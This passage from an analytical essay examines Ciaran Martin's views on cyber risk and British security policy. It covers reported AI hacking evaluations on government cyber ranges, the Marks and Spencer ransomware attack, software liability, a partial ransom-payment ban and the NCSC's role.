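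Martin also wrote in the post that security professionals' attitudes towards the AI companies had changed. Since April they had mostly shown respect and gratitude, some of it sincere and some of it, Martin thought, feigned out of necessity. After the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, veterans said that if they had tested tools this way, they would be facing lawsuits or awaiting trial. Martin agreed with Schneier, who had wondered what kind of international crisis would have followed if one of the models had been Chinese.

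### Harder tests and the warnings of December

In April Martin had left open how AI would perform against a good defence, and the evidence since then has become less reassuring. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. By OpenAI's definition, a model at that level could, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, then found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was 100%, up from 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evasion it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model.

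On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all twelve of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all eleven that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of them. AISI had spent five months building the range, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

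The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Zorz also set out the limits of the test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of the Windows security features. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. The company was small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Most importantly for Martin's argument, the well-organised defence that the models had now beaten included automated protection on the network's computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack.

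The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title is probably more alarming than one Martin would choose, but the post's judgements are more measured. KBY Technologies quoted the agency's caution that the results did not prove that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic standards. It expected defenders to be able to detect such attacks, though they would still need to respond in time.

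Almost all of this is compatible with what Martin had said. In April he said that AI's hacking ability was accelerating faster than expected and that people should improve their defences before it spread. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, took a position even closer to Martin's in November. He warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, Alexander Martin reported, but said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne said AI was instead exposing weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the NCSC's annual review, likewise predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

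Martin and the NCSC differ on how much weight to give a laboratory result. In August he worried that the obsession with AI tests was distracting from long-standing vulnerabilities. In December the NCSC used such a test to tell organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC has the better case, because Zero Energy was a far more demanding test than the one Martin discussed in April, and an attacker may now be able to spend a few hundred dollars to exploit a risk that a company accepted in 2025. But the NCSC is largely asking for the work Martin wanted people to concentrate on, such as patching, removing old systems and keeping tested backups.

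The warning that sounds most like a contradiction of Martin's reading came on 5 December from Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, MI6. Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, told the Doha Forum in Qatar that technological change was "accelerating the pace and scale of every threat". She said MI6 was tracking "emerging, potentially catastrophic risks" from AI, as reported in ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). That phrase covered much more than hacking, as it referred to rogue actors who might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or to attack critical infrastructure and the cryptography that protects the global economy. Her prediction for cyber security alone was "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption", and "disruption" is also the word Martin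 uses for the problem.

Metreweli's remarks on infrastructure are harder to explain as a matter of language. Martin's confidence depends partly on destructive tools staying with governments that weigh the consequences, and she described how that could fail. Both could be right, because she spoke of an emerging risk and Martin wrote in August that he saw no sign of a catastrophe. His argument about trains and aircraft explains why people would survive a computer failure, but it doesn't cover the cryptography risk, because it includes no manual fallback for a banking system whose encryption has stopped working.

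## What he wants from British security policy

Martin's policy advice follows from his view that the usual harm from cyber attacks is disruption. He wants British law to reward companies for keeping their services running and to make technology suppliers accountable for weaknesses in the products they sell. By early December 2026 the government had taken up part of his advice on ransom payments and incident reporting. It had done much less about software makers, and it still relied mostly on persuasion to influence ordinary companies such as retailers.

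### Incentives and the Marks and Spencer attack

Martin told MPs in July 2025 that the law gives every British organisation a reason to protect personal data from theft, but no comparable reason to prevent disruption, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). His usual example is the Irish health service, whose only legal breach in the 2021 attack was the leak of patients' data. He said British law was roughly the same in many places. He thinks companies have responded rationally by prioritising data protection over continuity, though he was not playing down data security.

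His British example was the retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S), which criminals attacked in spring 2025. They reportedly deceived its helpdesk, speaking English as native speakers, and once inside they behaved like ordinary users, which makes intruders hard to spot. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute who gave evidence alongside Martin, said the group that got in, Scattered Spider, had reportedly used off-the-shelf services from Russian criminals to deploy the ransomware. Martin told Computer Weekly that M&S was a well-run company that had not suddenly become stupid or negligent, and that people should ask what the law had required it to prioritise.

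DIGIT reported that M&S's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs the company lost about £10 million in profit for every week it could not trade online, and £300 million in all. M&S expected to recover more than a third of the £300 million from insurers. Losing that much at the weekly rate would take 30 weeks, and Norman was speaking only a few months after the attack, so much of the cost must have come from elsewhere or was still to come.

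The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which the insurance industry set up to measure such events, estimated the total cost of the M&S and Co-op attacks at between £270 million and £440 million, according to Computer Weekly. It classed them together as a Category 2 event on its "hurricane scale". M&S's figure for its own loss is above the low end of that range, which covers both companies. The two estimates may be compatible, because money that shoppers spend at a rival is a loss to M&S but not to the economy. MacColl sits with Martin on the centre's technical committee, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC's Ciaran Martin to lead new Cyber Monitoring Centre*. The centre's figures are therefore useful for judging the size of the loss, but they don't independently support either man's views on policy.

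The M&S case also suggests the best objection to Martin's argument. A company that loses £10 million a week already has a strong reason to stay online, and Norman said M&S had trebled its cyber staff. The threat of a fine would probably have added little. Martin's argument is stronger when applied to the country as a whole than to a single company. He accepted that M&S could look after itself, but he worried that the criminals had given hostile states a playbook. He had in mind Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that could cause dozens or hundreds of such disruptions at once, and which he compared to planting booby traps in critical infrastructure. Retailers have little commercial reason to prepare for a day when their suppliers and competitors are down too, so a legal duty could make a difference.

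But Martin has not said what that duty should be. He told MPs that it is very hard to decide which companies are critical. The food industry considers itself a critical sector, yet he thought no single food company was critical, and he could not say whether an attack that spread from M&S and the Co-op to Tesco would have counted as a critical incident. He preferred constant contact between companies and government, so that they would recognise a critical incident when it happened. That may help in a crisis, but a board deciding whether to pay for a backup ordering system needs to know in advance what the law requires.

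Insurance could influence companies that no infrastructure law covers. Martin wants the government to bring insurers together with victims, academics and security companies to agree a workable model. He said that after NotPetya, the insurance industry went down a "rabbit hole" about acts of war and produced wording that neither the government nor security experts understood. He also thought insurers asked for too many risk assessments and did too little to encourage useful tools, such as software that detects when an apparently normal user does something odd at two in the morning. He did not think the state needed to guarantee the market the way it had for terrorism insurance. MacColl was less hopeful, because insurers tend to relax their security demands when cover becomes easier to get.

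The government has mostly relied on asking companies to improve, as in its open letter of April 2026. In July it launched a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge, described in SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026). Signatories promise to make security a board responsibility, use the NCSC's Early Warning service and promote a basic security certificate among their suppliers, but nobody enforces these promises. Sixty organisations had signed, including M&S but not the Co-op or Jaguar Land Rover.

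The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would be compulsory, but for fewer organisations. It is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords will take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Regulated organisations would have to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72, even if it had not yet interrupted their service. Data centres and companies that run other firms' IT would also have to warn affected customers.

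The bill is the closest the government has come to Ciaran Martin's advice on incentives, because it regulates services as well as data. But the duty to warn customers would fall on a retailer's IT supplier rather than on the retailer. Most of the public sector is also outside the bill, as critics told Alexander Martin (2026) for *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. He also reported that the House of Lords National Resilience Committee had called the bill's scope limited and urged ministers to widen it. The committee used more alarming language than Ciaran Martin, warning of "potentially catastrophic risks" and telling ministers to stop being squeamish with the public. But its proposal for wider regulation, with regulators who can afford to enforce it, would deal with the gap he described.

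Officials now talk as if they agree with much of his diagnosis. The NCSC criticised "tech on the cheap" in November, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called a serious breach "extremely likely". But the National Cyber Action Plan, the government's strategy for defending the wider economy, was first due by the end of 2025. Officials now hope to publish it on 9 December, according to *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Alexander Martin, 2026).

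### Who should answer for insecure technology

In September 2026 Martin published "Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security" in his newsletter, *Ciaran's Crispy Cogitations*. In the subtitle, he says a four-thousand-year-old legal principle is critical to sorting out the "messy and misunderstood interface" between frontier AI and cyber security. A month earlier he had argued that every AI agent needs an owner who answers for what it does. He set out what he wants from software makers in evidence to MPs in 2025.

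Martin said that some breaches are the fault of a supplier further up the chain, such as Microsoft or a telecoms company, and that these suppliers "have no liability at all". Customers can suffer even if they do everything right. He had made a similar point in December 2022, in a series about data breaches at the Australian companies Optus and Medibank, when he said that digitisation "privatises public risk like never before". Private companies decide how much security to buy, but other people are also harmed when it fails.

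Another of his examples is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese spying operation against American telecoms companies. Because the spies did not interrupt the service, he said, the companies had no commercial incentive to stop them. In Britain the NCSC had worked with the telecoms industry on security improvements, which Parliament had then written into regulation. The example also shows a limit to his argument about continuity, because a telecoms company that had to meet only a resilience standard could keep every call connected while a foreign government listened in.

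For software, Martin pointed MPs to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which he described as making technology companies liable for faulty products they sell in Europe. He thought it was too early to judge the law, but noticed that American companies complained about it less than about other European rules. Britain had only a voluntary code of practice for software. In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to its own bill to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment would not make AI developers or software makers liable.

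The practical objection to liability is the size of modern software. Martin put Microsoft's version of this objection to MPs, asking how a regulator would penalise a company for one error somewhere in 90 billion lines of code, and agreed that this was difficult. A workable law would probably have to base liability on how a company looks for and repairs flaws, instead of punishing it for every flaw. AI strengthens the case for such a law, because a company that can search its code cheaply has less excuse not to. It is harder to say what an AI developer should owe the victim of a criminal who misused its model, especially if the model is open-weight.

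### Ransom payments

In January 2023 Martin called in his newsletter for "serious policy work" on ransoms. By March 2024 he was arguing in The Times for a ban on paying them, The Next Web reported in *Fresh call to ban ransomware payments divides cybersecurity experts* (2024). "We're not ready for one tomorrow," he wrote, according to the journalist Mathew Schwartz. "But we're not trying to get ready either."

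Martin told MPs that about three quarters of known ransomware comes from Russia or nearby, where British police cannot arrest the people responsible. Cutting off their income is therefore one of the few ways left to discourage them. MacColl added that criminals had barely changed their methods in four or five years because the old ones were still so profitable.

Opponents of a ban on ransom payments fear that desperate victims would pay illicitly and then avoid the police, according to RUSI's *UK floats ransomware payout ban for public sector*. Martin called many of the arguments against a ban "terrible". This one is stronger, because a ban that led victims to hide payments would leave investigators with less information than they have now.

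On 3 December 2026 the government announced a partial ban on ransom payments, which will apply to hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Medium and large organisations will have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours and send a further report after 28 days, Alexander Martin wrote in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026). The measures are not yet law, but ministers plan to put them into a National Security Bill.

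The reporting rule largely follows Ciaran Martin's advice. He had told MPs that mandatory reporting had "very little downside", since it would give the NCSC and the police better information with little burden on victims. He cited Australia, where he had done unpaid work on the national strategy. A similar rule there had caused no visible trouble in its first two months, though that was too short a time to show much benefit. The British rule also leaves out small organisations, although the government had originally wanted every victim to report.

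Earlier proposals would have made other victims tell officials before they paid, so that the government could block a payment that broke sanctions. The December announcement did not mention this. Victims will have to disclose payments, but only after making them. A retailer like M&S could therefore still pay, unless the government classed it as critical infrastructure or the payment broke sanctions. M&S did not tell MPs clearly whether it had paid in 2025. Under the new rules it would have to tell the government, though not necessarily the public.

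A ban limited to some sectors works only if criminals know whom it covers, or find out by failing to get paid. The government will not publish a full list of the infrastructure companies affected. Many attackers also choose victims opportunistically, so they may lock a hospital's systems before they learn about the ban.

That makes Martin's condition about being ready important. Michael Brunton-Spall, a senior official in the Government Cyber Unit, told the Lords committee that government and the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". The ban will therefore apply first to some of the organisations least able to recover without paying. The £90 million the government announced alongside it is for small and medium-sized businesses. Unless hospitals get comparable help to restore their systems quickly, the policy could reduce criminals' income while making some attacks worse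 for patients.

### What the state should do itself

Martin presents the NCSC as evidence that a government can do more than issue rules. He describes its creation as a move "from secret to open, and passive to active". GCHQ had protected official secrets since 1919, but he argues that nobody can protect a whole economy while working behind barbed wire in a building where staff cannot have mobile phones. The new agency had to talk to companies, take charge of major incidents and fix problems that the market would not.

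Martin gave MPs examples from his time running the NCSC. In 2018 it spotted unusual activity by North Korean thieves on the SWIFT banking network and warned the banks, and all 54 banks under attack blocked it. When an attack on Redcar and Cleveland council put services for vulnerable children at risk, NCSC staff slept in the office until they had finished the job. These are good cases for an active agency, but he chose them himself, and he admitted that the banks were among the richest and best-defended institutions in the country.

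The NCSC has found it harder to reach everybody else. Katharina Sommer of the security company NCC Group told the same hearing that only 1% of businesses and 2% of charities in a 2025 government survey named the NCSC as a source of information. Martin thinks it is unfair to expect small organisations to defend themselves as a bank would. He would rather make the technology they use more secure and send help when they are in serious trouble. An agency with limited staff cannot rescue every small firm, which makes his argument for holding suppliers responsible more important.

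Martin also favours keeping attackers and defenders together at GCHQ so that they can learn from each other. He told Computer Weekly that this arrangement is common among the Five Eyes countries but not in continental Europe. Its main drawback is that GCHQ's spies may want to exploit a flaw that its defenders want to fix, and outsiders cannot easily check which side wins. Martin's examples show that the NCSC can be useful within a spy agency, but not that a separate agency would do worse.

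He thinks people exaggerate the shortage of cyber skills. "You don't need that many ninjas," he said, as long as there are elite teams in government and some big companies, and a wider workforce that knows the basics. He admitted that GCHQ recruited more easily than most of government because it paid a little extra and offered an exciting mission. He expected recruitment to be harder at departments such as Work and Pensions, which suffered a cyber incident in November 2026. The government's recent plans fit his advice fairly well. They include £60 million for a national "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents, and a centre in Manchester to train government specialists.

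His call for a thriving private security industry warrants more caution, because he works for companies that would benefit. MacColl, speaking as a researcher, supported part of the argument when he told MPs that the NCSC depends heavily on large American security companies for information about attacks, but that dependence on a few foreign suppliers is also a concern. Martin himself said that nobody, even in the United States, had made serious money selling cyber security to small businesses. A bigger industry may help banks and large retailers, but on his own evidence it is unlikely to protect the small firms that most need help.
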